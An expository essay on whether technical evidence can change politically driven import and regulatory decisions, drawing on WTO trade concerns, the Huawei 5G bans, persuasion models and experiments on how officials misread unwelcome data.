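# Technical evidence and politically driven regulatory decisions

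## What a politically driven decision is and what evidence can change in it

Governments regularly decide whether foreign goods such as beef, pesticides, aircraft, telephone equipment and now AI models are safe enough to let in. Most of these decisions are routine. A regulator compares the product with a standard, and few people outside the trade hear of the result. But some products arrive during a dispute between two countries, an election or a trade negotiation, and politics starts to drive the decision. The seller or its government usually responds by sending more data. Political scientists and trade lawyers have long asked whether that data can still change the decision. The question has become practical for AI, because several governments now run institutes that test models and will have to decide how far to trust one another's results.

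Here, a technical assessment is a documented finding about how a product or system behaves, together with the method that produced it. The sender is the party that presents the assessment, and the receiver is the government that must decide.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives an idea of how common these disagreements are. Any member government can object to another's import rules in the WTO's committee on food safety and animal and plant health. The committee calls such an objection a "specific trade concern", and WTO (2024) counted 575 from 1995 to the end of 2023. Members took up 79 at the committee's June 2026 meeting, compared with 71 the previous November, according to Food Safety News' *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (2026). Members first raised one of the 79, about import restrictions over BSE (mad cow disease), in June 2004, and had raised it 53 times by March 2025,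 according to Food Safety News' *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (2025). The 53rd discussion is unlikely to have supplied data that the earlier ones lacked.

### A matter of degree

A politically driven decision is a regulatory decision that depends more on alliances, domestic politics or bargaining than on measurements of risk. Almost all decisions depend on both, and the balance varies between countries even for the same product.

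Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, offers an unusually clear view of this because so many governments had to take a position on it at about the same time. In *The US Way or Huawei?*, Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023) placed 70 states on a four-point scale, from unrestricted use of Huawei in 5G mobile networks to a full ban, as of 15 October 2021, and tested which features of a state predicted its place on the scale. The size of the American military presence was the best predictor. With the other variables in the model held at their averages, a state with the smallest presence had a 44% likelihood of using Huawei freely and a 2% likelihood of banning it fully. For a state with the largest presence, the likelihoods were 5% and 25%. Reliance on American weapons was also associated with tighter restrictions, while trade with the United States made no detectable difference.

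Huawei sold the same kinds of equipment to countries with and without American bases, so differences in the equipment can hardly explain the pattern, while dependence on American protection can. But a country with many American soldiers also has more worth spying on, so a sober risk assessment would make it warier too. There are also many exceptions. South Korea and Kuwait both host large American garrisons, yet Christie and colleagues coded South Korea as open to Huawei and Kuwait as using it freely. Their third category, "considerable restrictions", also includes countries whose operators had simply signed with Nokia or Ericsson, which a firm may do because of price.

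One way to tell whether politics or measurement drove a decision is to check whether its timing follows political events or new readings. A ban on fish that ends the week two leaders reconcile, with no new readings taken, was driven by politics, while one that ends when contamination falls below a published limit was driven by measurement. The test works well for residues in food. It works less well for a hidden back door in a telephone network, because the danger there depends partly on what the supplier's government might order the supplier to do, which no laboratory can measure. In that case a diplomatic crisis is evidence about the risk, and a government that reacts to it may be reasoning properly.

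The other test is to ask the government what finding would change its mind. Chile said it would buy 5G equipment from any company that met "set technical standards for cybersecurity", in the words that Christie and colleagues quote. A seller given that answer knows what to do next. A government may instead demand proof that a system contains no hidden flaw, which no finite amount of testing can supply. So the answer should count only if somebody could produce the finding. A refusal to answer is harder to interpret, since a government may withhold its conditions for ordinary bargaining reasons. It is much more telling when a government asks for a particular result, receives it, and then asks for another.

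Failing these tests does not necessarily mean behaving badly. *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) distinguishes two ways of settling a policy dispute. In a technocratic settlement, the parties agree to let evidence decide. In a democratic settlement, popular support decides, typically because the parties differ over values or interests that no fact would reconcile. If a country's citizens reject a product on principle, its government can honestly say that no measurement would change its decision. The problem arises when a government presents a democratic decision as a technocratic one, and senders waste years on the data it claims to want.

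### Four routes for evidence from abroad

Technical evidence reaches a foreign government by four main routes, which differ in who did the measuring and how much of the evidence the government can check.

A company may submit its own tests. It knows the product better than anyone but also has the most to gain from a favourable reading, so regulators discount what it sends. In trade disputes, the company's government often takes up its case. Wolfe (2020), in *Reforming WTO Conflict Management*, traces one example through the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade. In December 2018 the European Union gave notice that it would not renew its approval of chlorothalonil, a fungicide. Two months later, six governments sent comments to the EU's enquiry point, the office every WTO member must keep for such questions. At the committee's March meeting, three delegations asked questions in writing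 and seven asked them orally, and the EU later replied in writing. The matter came up again at the next two meetings.

An allied government may also hand over a dossier, as the United States did in 2020 when it pressed Britain to exclude Huawei. An ally can draw on secret intelligence that no company has, but because of that secrecy the receiving government often cannot inspect the sources. Powerful allies also seldom send a dossier without applying other pressure. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, warned that countries using Huawei could lose intelligence sharing and military ties with the United States. If a government gives way after such a warning, the dossier, the threat or both may have changed its decision.

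An international body may write a report, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did on the release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Such a body has no commercial interest, but the receiver took no part in the work and can always object that the body answered the wrong question or relied on samples that the interested state provided.

The remaining route is joint measurement, a test that the doubting government helps to design, run or analyse. One advantage is what the William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* describes as "process use", in which people who take part in a study come to think and act differently because they took part, whatever the study finds. A government that chose the samples also has fewer ways to dismiss the result, although it gains new ways to stall the test.

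### Verdict, scope, timing, reasons

Evidence can change four things about a decision. People who ask whether evidence "worked" usually mean only whether the ban ended, which is too narrow a question.

It can change the verdict, meaning whether the government admits the product or refuses it.

Technical evidence can change the scope and conditions of a politically driven decision. In January 2020 the British government let Huawei into the country's 5G network but kept it out of the sensitive parts. Belgium moved that June to bar "high-risk vendors" from the core of its network. Without some technical account of which parts of a network matter most, a government can only allow or ban a vendor entirely.

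Evidence can change the timing of a decision, which sometimes determines the outcome. Canada put off its Huawei decision for so long that operators excluded the company on their own, fearing that they would otherwise have to replace the equipment later. By the time Ottawa moved to a ban in May 2022, operators had already carried out much of it. Evidence can speed up a decision, but it can also delay one, since a government can put off deciding for another year by commissioning another study.

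Finally, evidence can change the reasons that the government gives. This matters even while an exporter's goods are still held at the border, because a government that defends a ban with a contamination reading, rather than an appeal to sovereignty, gives its critics a number to check. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) makes a related point about the complaint that politicians cite science only to confirm what they already believe. Once politicians argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged. But evidence can also leave whoever sent it worse off, because a government that loses the argument over its measurements may keep the ban and switch to reasons that nobody can test.

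### Weiss and Boswell on what officials do with research

The standard vocabulary for the uses of research comes from Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied from the 1970s onward what officials did with social science. Instrumental use is the kind most researchers hope for: an official has a decision to make, a study supplies the missing information, and the official acts on it. Conceptual use is slower and more diffuse, a change in how officials understand a problem. Political use occurs when officials have already taken a position and reach for research to defend it. (Her 1979 article also had a separate "tactical" category for research that an agency sponsors for reasons unrelated to its content, such as deflecting criticism. Later lists tend to fold the two together.)

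Weiss thought instrumental use was rare because it requires many conditions to be met at once. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 article, lists them. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, well supported and easy to understand, and they must arrive while the decision makers are still considering the question. They must also not conflict with strong political interests, a condition that a politically driven decision will often fail before anyone has read the study.

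The other two uses are more valuable than they sound. Conaway quotes Weiss's 1977 remark that officials use research less to reach solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". A foreign dossier may change no votes in the year it arrives but still give officials a category, such as "high-risk vendor", that they apply to later companies. On political use, Weiss doubted that research could change a hardened position, but she thought a study had a better chance when partisans were ready to fight for it. The most useful reader of a foreign dossier may therefore be the minister's domestic opponent.

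Boswell divided the political use of expertise into two kinds, a distinction that helps with real cases. An organisation uses expertise to legitimise itself when it wants to be seen as a body that consults experts and so deserves its budget and powers. The content of the research hardly matters for this purpose. An organisation uses expertise to substantiate a position when it wants backing for a particular policy in a contested field, and then the conclusion of the research matters a great deal and the method rather little.

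These uses can be distinguished by how officials behave. Officials who use research instrumentally follow its details closely and have no special reason to advertise it. Those who want legitimacy publicise as widely as they can that they have research, but keep only loose ties with the people who produce it. Those who want support for a position help to choose the topics and then publicise the research selectively.

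Boswell looked for these signs in the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 to supply data on migration and asylum. Its official purpose was instrumental. Yet a study on the voluntary return of migrants was due months after the governments had discussed the subject, and one on the reception of asylum seekers appeared when the relevant law was already in force. Few Commission staff outside the small group that ran the network knew its work. The evidence is thin, with about nine interviews, ten questionnaires and three observed meetings, and Boswell chose a case in which symbolic use was likely. The case shows that an organisation can fund expertise for years without using it much, but not that most do.

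The network's history also shows a trade-off in joint measurement between independence and government acceptance. The Commission first wanted independent researchers to run the network. Interior ministries wanted control over information on such a sensitive topic, so they insisted on choosing their own representatives, mostly officials. One Commission official came to see the hope of an objective view as naive, since "it will be politically instrumentalized by one side or the other". The Commission settled for less independence, but it also thought governments that helped produce a study might be more likely to endorse it.

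### Why it is hard to tell whether evidence made the difference

When a government changes its policy a few months after receiving a technical assessment, the assessment may not be the cause, because several other things have usually happened in between. Thomas, in *A decade of reform has left the government better equipped*, a commentary for the British think tank Institute for Government, lists the influences on the January 2020 Huawei decision. Officials appeared to have concluded that they could contain the risk, or at least that Huawei was already so well established in British networks that 5G added little to it. Ministers also had to consider the offence to the Trump administration, and they were keen on digital investment. Technical advice and economic enthusiasm both favoured admitting Huawei, so anyone who credits the advice has to explain why the enthusiasm would not have been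 enough alone.

Asking the participants how they used evidence is of limited help. Researchers can't observe an official's reasoning, and the National Research Council doubts that officials themselves can sharply separate one kind of use from another. Citations don't settle the question either, because an official may cite a report after being persuaded by it or while looking for an excuse.

Researchers can see only some of the disagreements between governments over regulation. Wolfe's figures on technical barriers to trade show that from 1995 until early 2019, governments sent the WTO some 34,000 notices of new or changed rules. These led to 580 specific trade concerns, and only six disputes reached a report from the WTO's appeal body. Governments also comment on each other's rules directly, and these exchanges are almost invisible to outsiders. Between 2005 and 2014 the EU raised 161 concerns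 in the food safety and technical barriers committees, but it sent 818 comments directly to other governments' enquiry points. The EU is the only member that publishes such figures. Horn, Mavroidis and Wijkström, in *In the Shadow of the DSU*, conclude that the committees' work appears to defuse a good deal of friction that never becomes a formal dispute.

Famous disputes understate how often evidence changes decisions, because they leave out disagreements that were settled privately. Suppose evidence settles 60 of 100 disagreements by letter, and the other 40 become public disputes, in which evidence changes only two decisions. A historian who studies only the public disputes will report a success rate of 5%, when the true rate is 62%. Nobody knows the real proportions.

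Concerns can also end quietly for reasons other than evidence. Members reported 41 food and plant safety concerns as resolved in 2024, and by a 2026 count in Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting*, they had reported about half of the relevant concerns before the WTO's goods council as wholly or partly resolved. Wolfe warns that an apparent resolution may reflect a shift among domestic lobbies or a side-payment on an unrelated issue. Governments are reluctant to report such deals, especially those that favour one trading partner over the rest. He also cites research finding that these discussions fail when the issue is inherently political, either at home or between the two countries. The quiet successes are therefore probably concentrated among decisions that were not very political to begin with, and we could infer little about the Huawei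 case from a high success rate among them.

Cases are most informative when the evidence and the politics favor opposite decisions. If a government bans a product after an ally sends it a dossier against that product, which a rival makes, the ban was to be expected from the alliance alone. If the government admits the product despite the ally's pressure, as Britain did in January 2020, its own technical advice is a plausible cause, though commercial interest is another.

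## What theories of persuasion predict

Technical advice and commercial interest both favoured letting Huawei into British networks in January 2020, and no formula can determine which of them persuaded ministers. Simple algebra can show how strong evidence must be to outweigh a given political motive, and when no evidence would be strong enough. Economists and political scientists have built more complex models of why a government believes or disbelieves someone who wants something from it.

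### A rule for a government that gains from saying no

Suppose a government must either allow or ban a foreign product. Allowing it brings a benefit V, such as cheaper food or faster networks. If the product is dangerous, allowing it also does harm H, and the government puts the probability of danger at p. A government that cared about nothing else would allow the product whenever V − pH was at least zero. Now add B, the political gain from a ban, meaning whatever the government gets by refusing even if the product is perfectly safe: an ally's goodwill, perhaps, or a chip to trade in some other negotiation. The government then allows the product only if

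V − pH ≥ B.

Rearranging gives the decision threshold, the highest probability of danger at which the government would still allow the product:

p* = (V − B)/H.

In an invented example, V = 10, H = 100 and p = 0.2. With no politics in the decision (B = 0), the threshold is 0.1. The government's estimate of the probability of danger is twice that, so it reasonably bans the product.

To reverse that, a passed test would have to lower the odds of danger from 1/4 (a probability of 0.2) to 1/9 (the threshold of 0.1). By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a passed test divides the odds of danger by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a pass is if the product is safe than if it is dangerous. The test therefore needs a ratio of (1/4)/(1/9), or 2.25. Even a mediocre test can reach that, such as one that passes every safe product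 and 44% of dangerous ones. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that one report is better news than another, whatever the receiver believed beforehand, exactly when its likelihood ratio is higher.

Politics raises the bar, at first gently and then very steeply.

| Political gain B | Decision threshold p* | Likelihood ratio a passed test needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 3.9 |
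| 6 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 24.75 |
| 10 or more | 0 or below | no evidence is enough |

At B = 6 the political gain from a ban offsets more than half the benefit of the product, yet a test that lets through one dangerous product in six would still change the government's decision. At B = 10 the government would need absolute certainty that the product was harmless, and above 10 it would ban the product even with that certainty. Evidence can therefore work despite politics if the political gain is smaller than the benefit of admission.

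B can also be negative, if a government would gain politically from approving a product. At B = −10 the threshold rises to 0.2, and the government admits the product without a test. It may still commission a technical study first, and an observer who saw the study and then the approval would wrongly credit the study for the decision.

Evidence can also affect a decision by changing the options rather than the estimated probability of danger. Suppose engineers show that keeping the product out of sensitive places would cut H from 100 to 30, while cutting V only from 10 to 8. With B = 2, the threshold for full admission is 0.08, so a government that puts the probability of danger at 0.2 would not fully admit the product. The threshold for admission with conditions is (8 − 2)/30 = 0.2, so the government can now admit the product with conditions without changing its estimate of the danger.

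Nobody observes B, so an analyst can explain any stubborn ban afterwards by declaring that B must have been large, but this reasoning is circular. The rule is useful only where something other than the decision indicates B, such as the American troop numbers that Christie and colleagues used, or an election or summit that changed the stakes on a known date. The rule also treats B as fixed, although newspaper coverage of a passed test may lower it by making a ban embarrassing to defend. In the table, a drop in B from 6 to 4 cuts the ratio that the sender needs from 6 to 3.9.

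### When the receiver doubts the sender

So far the government has believed the test report. But the report usually comes from a company or a government that wants a yes. Let s be the probability, in the receiver's eyes, that the sender would report a pass whatever happened. Otherwise the sender tests honestly, and a dangerous product gets through only when the test misses it. If d is the detection rate, the probability that the test exposes a product that really is dangerous, and safe products always pass, then a reported pass has a likelihood ratio of

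1/[s + (1 − s)(1 − d)].

When the government completely trusts the sender, a pass on a good test (d = 0.95) has a likelihood ratio of 20, well above the B = 6 needed to lift the ban. If the government puts s at 0.2, the ratio falls to about 4.2, and the ban stays.

The sender's engineers cannot solve this by building a better test, which would be their natural response. Even with a perfect test (d = 1), the ratio is 1/s = 5, and the government needs 6. Repeating the test doesn't help either, because a sender willing to fake one pass would presumably fake ten. Reducing the suspicion does help. If s falls from 0.2 to 0.12, the original test is good enough. A second report from another sender would also be enough if that sender's honesty and test are independent of the first's, since the two ratios multiply to about 17. Two allied agencies that share data and a foreign policy are not independent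 in this sense, so the second report adds much less.

Joint measurement is also attractive because it acts on s directly, but its benefit is limited too. A government that starts with p at 0.5 instead of 0.2 needs a ratio of 24 when B = 6, and the good test cannot reach that even when it is run honestly. This situation is probably common, because suspicion of a foreign product and suspicion of its sponsor tend to arise together.

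All of this assumes that officials update their beliefs according to Bayes's rule, but what they already want may influence how they interpret the evidence.

### Claims, disclosures and tests announced in advance

The number s does not show how a sender's opportunities to mislead depend on the rules of the exchange. Frechette (2017) sorts the main economic models by whether the receiver can verify what the sender says and whether the sender can commit to a way of reporting before learning the facts.

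Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the least promising case, in which the sender makes no commitment, loses nothing by making a claim, and makes claims that can't be checked. In an allow-or-ban decision, every sender who wants approval says the product is safe, so s is 1, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the claim has no effect.

An exporter can still convey some information when the decision is a matter of degree. Suppose the exporter knows how safe its product is, while the government knows only that the safety level is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The government wants to set an import quota equal to the safety level, and the exporter wants a quota 0.1 higher. The government cannot trust exact figures, because if it did, the exporter would add 0.1 to them. It can believe a coarse report, "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and respond with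 a quota at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An exporter whose product is exactly at 0.3 would like a quota of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and every other exporter does better by reporting the true category. Smaller disagreements allow finer categories, but at a disagreement of 0.25 even the two-category report is no longer credible. Crawford and Sobel showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

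One problem with the model is that it has several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour. In one of them, the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, however close their interests are. Another problem is realism. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, points out that communication usually runs through several channels at once, and that misreporting carries a penalty in some of them. A ministry that lies to a foreign regulator this year, for example, has to deal with the same regulator next year. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* includes such a penalty for the sender, which grows as the message strays further from the truth.

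In Milgrom's model, a sender can conceal data but cannot falsify it. His main example is a salesman and a buyer, but he also names a regulated firm and its regulator. Suppose ten exporters have products with safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score, and the regulator knows that every exporter has a score. The exporter with a 10 publishes it. The regulator then assumes the others average 5, so those with 6 to 9 publish too. The average of the remaining scores falls and more exporters publish, until only the exporter with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. Because the regulator treats silence as the worst possible news, the senders disclose everything.

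This result depends on the regulator knowing that the data exist, so an importing government can't always just wait for them. As Milgrom notes, the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no customs authority can do. He also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the available observations. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer allows for that, which requires knowing how many observations there were. A product that has a 50% chance of passing each test run will pass at least five of 20 runs more than 99% of the time, and the dossier may include only five of those passes.

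*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* takes this objection further. When the receiver is unsure what the sender knows, the chain of disclosures can break down, because silence may have an innocent explanation. In the earlier example, the government puts the probability of danger at 0.2. If it also thinks there is a 40% chance that the exporter never ran the test, an exporter with a failed result can stay silent, and its silence raises the probability of danger only to about 0.38. If the government knew that the exporter had run the test, silence would reveal the failure. Secret intelligence creates the same problem. An ally that leaves gaps in a dossier can always say that it is protecting its sources, and the receiver cannot tell which gaps protect sources and which hide weak evidence.

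In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the sender chooses the test but must report the result, whatever it is. In their example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts everyone incriminated, which is 60% of defendants. She knows how the investigation was designed, but she would do no better by ignoring the result.

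An exporter can do the same with a regulator. In the running example with B = 0, the exporter's best test passes all safe products and 44% of dangerous ones, so a pass leaves the government exactly at its threshold. The exporter gets in 89% of the time, compared with 80% under a perfect test. With B = 6, the test can pass only one in six dangerous products, and the exporter gets in 83% of the time. The friendlier government therefore gets the less informative test. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the general point that closer preferences can reduce how much the sender communicates, contrary to earlier work on strategic communication.

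Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that it is a strong assumption that a sender can bind itself like this, but they list cases where it roughly holds. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies must submit a trial's design to the regulator before the trial begins. Across a border, there is usually no court to enforce the promise. Frechette's experiment treats commitment as a matter of degree. The sender chooses a reporting rule, then learns the facts and may secretly revise the rule, and the receiver's message comes from the original rule only with some known probability. A foreign regulator faces much the same uncertainty, but doesn't know the probability.

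The model also assumes that sender and receiver start with the same beliefs, which is seldom true of an exporter and a hostile government. It is still useful as an upper limit, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other communication arrangement, including disclosure and unverifiable talk, gives the sender a larger gain. If a sender who could commit to any test would still fail to change a government's decision, better communication would fail too.

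### Evidence that goes against the sender's interest

A distrusted sender has two further ways of being believed, and both depend on doing something that a dishonest sender would find unattractive.

One is to find an unlikely witness. Calvert's 1985 model of political advice showed that a rational decision maker can have good reason to consult biased advisers, even when their advice is no easier to get than anyone else's. Suppose a friendly adviser clears every safe product and 80% of the dangerous ones. A clearance from this adviser has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. If a hostile adviser clears half the safe products and 5% of the dangerous ones, a clearance has a ratio of 10, which would be enough for the government with B = 6. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn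 a leader about a bad proposal in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

The calculation is less encouraging for the exporter than it looks, because the hostile adviser also rejects half the safe products. Calvert also found that the same reasoning can make it rational for leaders to seek advice that supports their existing preference, so a government may have a sensible reason for never calling the unlikely witness. Advisers may also slant their advice once they know how the leader will use it. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader chooses between an aligned adviser and a better-informed one with a stronger bias. As that bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful. When it grows further, the leader drops the informed one.

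The other way is to take a serious risk. Andrew Kydd, a scholar of international relations, modelled how two states that distrust each other can build trust through gestures that an untrustworthy state would not make. His main case was the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's effort to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. The risk has to be small enough for a trustworthy state to accept but large enough to deter an untrustworthy one. This works only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to gain cooperation.

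An exporting government could let foreign inspectors take samples wherever they like. Suppose 80% of honest senders would offer this, and 10% of those who would fake a pass. The offer alone then lowers s, the probability that the sender would fake a pass, from 0.2 to about 0.03. A pass on the original test then has a likelihood ratio of nearly 13 instead of 4.2, even if the sender runs the test.

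Offensive realists, who hold that states compete for power because they can never be sure of each other's intentions, reply that a prudent state must assume the worst, so no gesture is big enough to reassure it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of its effects, with a reservation about how often the players cooperated. The result counts against the claim that reassurance is impossible in principle. It is weak evidence of how large a concession a suspicious government would need, because laboratory players have no voters at home and lose little if they trust the wrong partner.

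### What the models leave fixed

Kamenica (2019) separates three ways of influencing what someone does: changing their incentives, making an outcome easier for them to achieve, and giving them information. The models above concern information. Information changes p in the decision rule, but a sender who faces B greater than V needs to change incentives or make the outcome easier to achieve. Political scientists have focused more on where V, H and B come from, and on whether evidence can change them too.

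Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on knowledge and power, credits "epistemic communities", which are networks of recognised professionals who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Officials who face an unfamiliar problem, such as damage to the invisible ozone layer, may not know what their state's interest is, so they ask experts to interpret the problem. The experts frame it, propose policies and sometimes take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes routine. In terms of the rule, a government without a settled B takes its estimates of V and H from the experts, and if other governments listen to members of the same network, their policies converge.

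Haas acknowledges that the theory has limits. John Ikenberry's study in the same issue, of economists who planned the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. Haas adds that the international distribution of power still strongly conditions how far states follow expert networks. He also limits the theory to knowledge of physical and social processes, explicitly excluding guesses about other states' intentions. The theory is therefore much more useful for questions about contaminated fish than for questions about what a foreign supplier's government might order the supplier to do. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objects that most later research looked only at groups of scientists and relied on single cases. Such research can show that experts were present when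 a policy changed, but it rarely shows what would have happened without them.

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) argues that a leader plays two games at once, bargaining with other governments while trying to win ratification, formal or informal, from constituents at home. He calls all the international agreements that constituents would ratify the "win-set". A foreign dossier can therefore fully convince a trade minister and still achieve nothing, if farmers or the legislature would reject any agreement based on it. His opening example, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, is more hopeful for those sending evidence. Foreign pressure helped change national policies because a faction inside each government already wanted the change and had been losing the argument. Evidence from abroad could help such a faction in the same way, which fits Weiss's view that research needs partisans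 ready to fight for it.

The weakness of Putnam's account is that a small win-set helps a negotiator, who can claim that any concession would fail at home. Governments therefore have a motive to exaggerate domestic opposition. Outsiders can observe the refusal and the reason given for it, but a win-set is as hard for them to measure as B.

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) makes the most pessimistic argument of the group. He accepts that scientists do their work honestly and well, and argues that sound science itself makes disputes worse. Nature is complicated enough for different disciplines to produce different bodies of sound fact, and each side can assemble a respectable case from them. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". For example, molecular biologists tend to focus on the trait they designed into a genetically modified crop, while ecologists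 focus on what might spread. Neither group has made a mistake that more data would correct.

His best evidence is the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. For over a decade, scientists working for the US Department of Energy estimated that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock. Critics then pushed the department to drill a tunnel to the depth of the planned store. Rock samples there contained traces of Cold War bomb tests, which suggested that water had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts widened the range to between 1 and 30 millimetres, and attempts to reproduce the rock analysis gave highly inconsistent results. Twenty years of research had widened the uncertainty, whereas a simple reading of the decision rule predicts that research will narrow it until p falls clearly on one side of the threshold. The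 government moved the project forward anyway in 2002, because by then politicians who favoured it controlled the decision.

Sarewitz also gives evidence that some disputes are not about p at all. In many European countries, majorities told surveys that they would refuse genetically modified food even if it were safe, good for the environment and cheaper. These people object to things that safety tests don't measure, such as the power of multinational companies, so their objection belongs in the rule's B term. But WTO rules require governments to justify restrictions on this food with a scientific risk assessment. A government that defers to these voters therefore has to argue about toxicity, and exporters respond with toxicity data.

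Sarewitz claims that more science makes things worse, and Yucca Mountain shows that it can leave experts less certain than before. But the earlier, narrower range came from an agency with strong reasons to keep the project moving, and a decision maker is better off knowing that the seepage rate is unsettled than relying on a figure that only looked settled. In a footnote, Sarewitz concedes that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, is a counterexample. One family of chemicals was the main cause, diplomats were already receptive, and the manufacturer DuPont had invented substitutes. Haas counts the same treaty as a success for an expert community. The two accounts are compatible if the substitutes reduced what governments stood to lose by acting, so that the existing science became enough for them to act.

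Sarewitz proposes a "quiet period" in which scientific claims lose their special authority while politicians argue openly about values. Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, object that this restores the clean line between facts and values that his own article argues against. If disciplines carry values, nobody can set the science aside and debate the values alone. This objection weakens his remedy more than his claim that science makes environmental controversies worse.

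### Predictions that evidence can test

If the decision rule is roughly right, some bans should end when the political gain from them falls, even if nobody has learned anything new about the product. Evidence should end a ban mostly where the benefit of admitting the product clearly exceeds that gain. Where it doesn't, a government that gets the result it asked for can be expected to ask for another. Several cases in which new data ended a ban while the political gain plainly outweighed the benefit would count heavily against the rule.

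The formula for distrust implies that, once a test is reasonably good, its source should matter more than its precision. A simple test that the receiver helped to run should be more persuasive than a sophisticated one that the exporter ran alone, and a tenth report from the same exporter should add almost nothing. As Kydd's model suggests, a gesture should help if it gives foreign inspectors real freedom, but not if the exporter can stage-manage it.

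The theories make different predictions about friendly governments. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts franker reports between parties with similar interests. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model predicts that a sender who can commit to a test will choose an easier one when the receiver needs little persuading. Evidence that exporters submit their weakest tests to their closest allies would favour Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

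Haas's account implies that, as research accumulates, governments that listen to the same experts will converge, particularly on new problems where they have no settled position. Sarewitz's implies that the list of disputed questions will instead grow until the dispute over values is resolved. On Putnam's argument, foreign evidence should change a decision mainly where somebody inside the receiving country already wants the change and can use the evidence.

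Most of these predictions assume that individual officials follow Bayes's rule. For such an official, a test that might raise their confidence in a view must also be capable of lowering it. Officials should therefore move towards a finding that is awkward for their side about as readily as towards a welcome one of equal strength. If they move only towards welcome findings, the likelihood ratios in the table are too low, and a sender would need stronger evidence than those ratios imply, even when B is small.

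## Experiments on how officials respond to evidence

Researchers can test whether unwelcome findings sway officials by randomly giving similar officials different evidence and comparing what they conclude or do. Since the mid-2010s, economists and political scientists have run such experiments on town councillors, mayors, aid officials and World Bank staff. Danish politicians often misread a simple table when they disliked its message, while some Brazilian mayors changed how they collected taxes after a 45-minute talk about research. How far the officials had already committed themselves on the subject explains much of the apparent conflict between these results.

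### Misreading a simple table

Motivated reasoning means interpreting evidence so that it supports a conclusion one already favours. It is hard to measure because two people can read the same study differently and both have good reasons. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, avoided this problem by using tables that had only one correct reading. In November 2014 they emailed all 2,445 members of Denmark's city councils, and 954 answered. The councillors first said whether they preferred public bodies or private firms to deliver public services, a contested subject in Danish politics. Later they saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to say which school did better. The table gave numbers of parents, so the councillors had to calculate for themselves that 84% were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other.

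Some councillors saw the names "school A" and "school B", and others saw a public school and a private one. A second experiment did the same with road maintenance. With neutral names, between 73% and 77% answered correctly, and accuracy was unrelated to the councillors' political views. With the political labels, estimated accuracy was 84% to 98% among councillors whose views the figures most supported, and 38% to 61% among those whose views they most contradicted. Weak arithmetic therefore can't explain the gap. The effect of the labels was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons, which was on roads. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar, slightly weaker pattern.

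Some of these answers may be defensible. A councillor who has watched private schools do badly for years has reason to doubt one table that favours them, although the researchers asked for a judgement on the figures alone. Others may have understood the table but answered out of loyalty, because a wrong answer in a survey has no consequences for them. Officials who understood the figures but answered wrongly might still act on them, which matters to anyone sending evidence.

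Another experiment in the survey tested the effect of sending more data, which is what exporters usually do next. The councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation provider on one, three or five types of injury. For every type, about 83% of one provider's patients recovered and about 75% of the other's, so the extra data supported the same answer. Where the private provider did better, the gap in accuracy between the most favourable and the most hostile councillors widened from 28 percentage points with one type of injury to 50 with five. Baekgaard and colleagues had expected more evidence to overcome preference. The gap also widened where the public provider did better, but that result could have been chance. Most of the change came from councillors who liked the answer, whose accuracy rose from 77% to 92%, while the accuracy of the others barely changed.

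Bayes's rule doesn't predict this, because more evidence in one direction should move both camps that way. The councillors may have had too much to read and picked out what suited them, or the extra reading may have given them more material for defending their position. They may also have been avoiding the discomfort of being wrong, but three surveys of more than 4,100 Danish voters on immigration count against that explanation, according to PsyPost's *Why voters reject opposing facts*.

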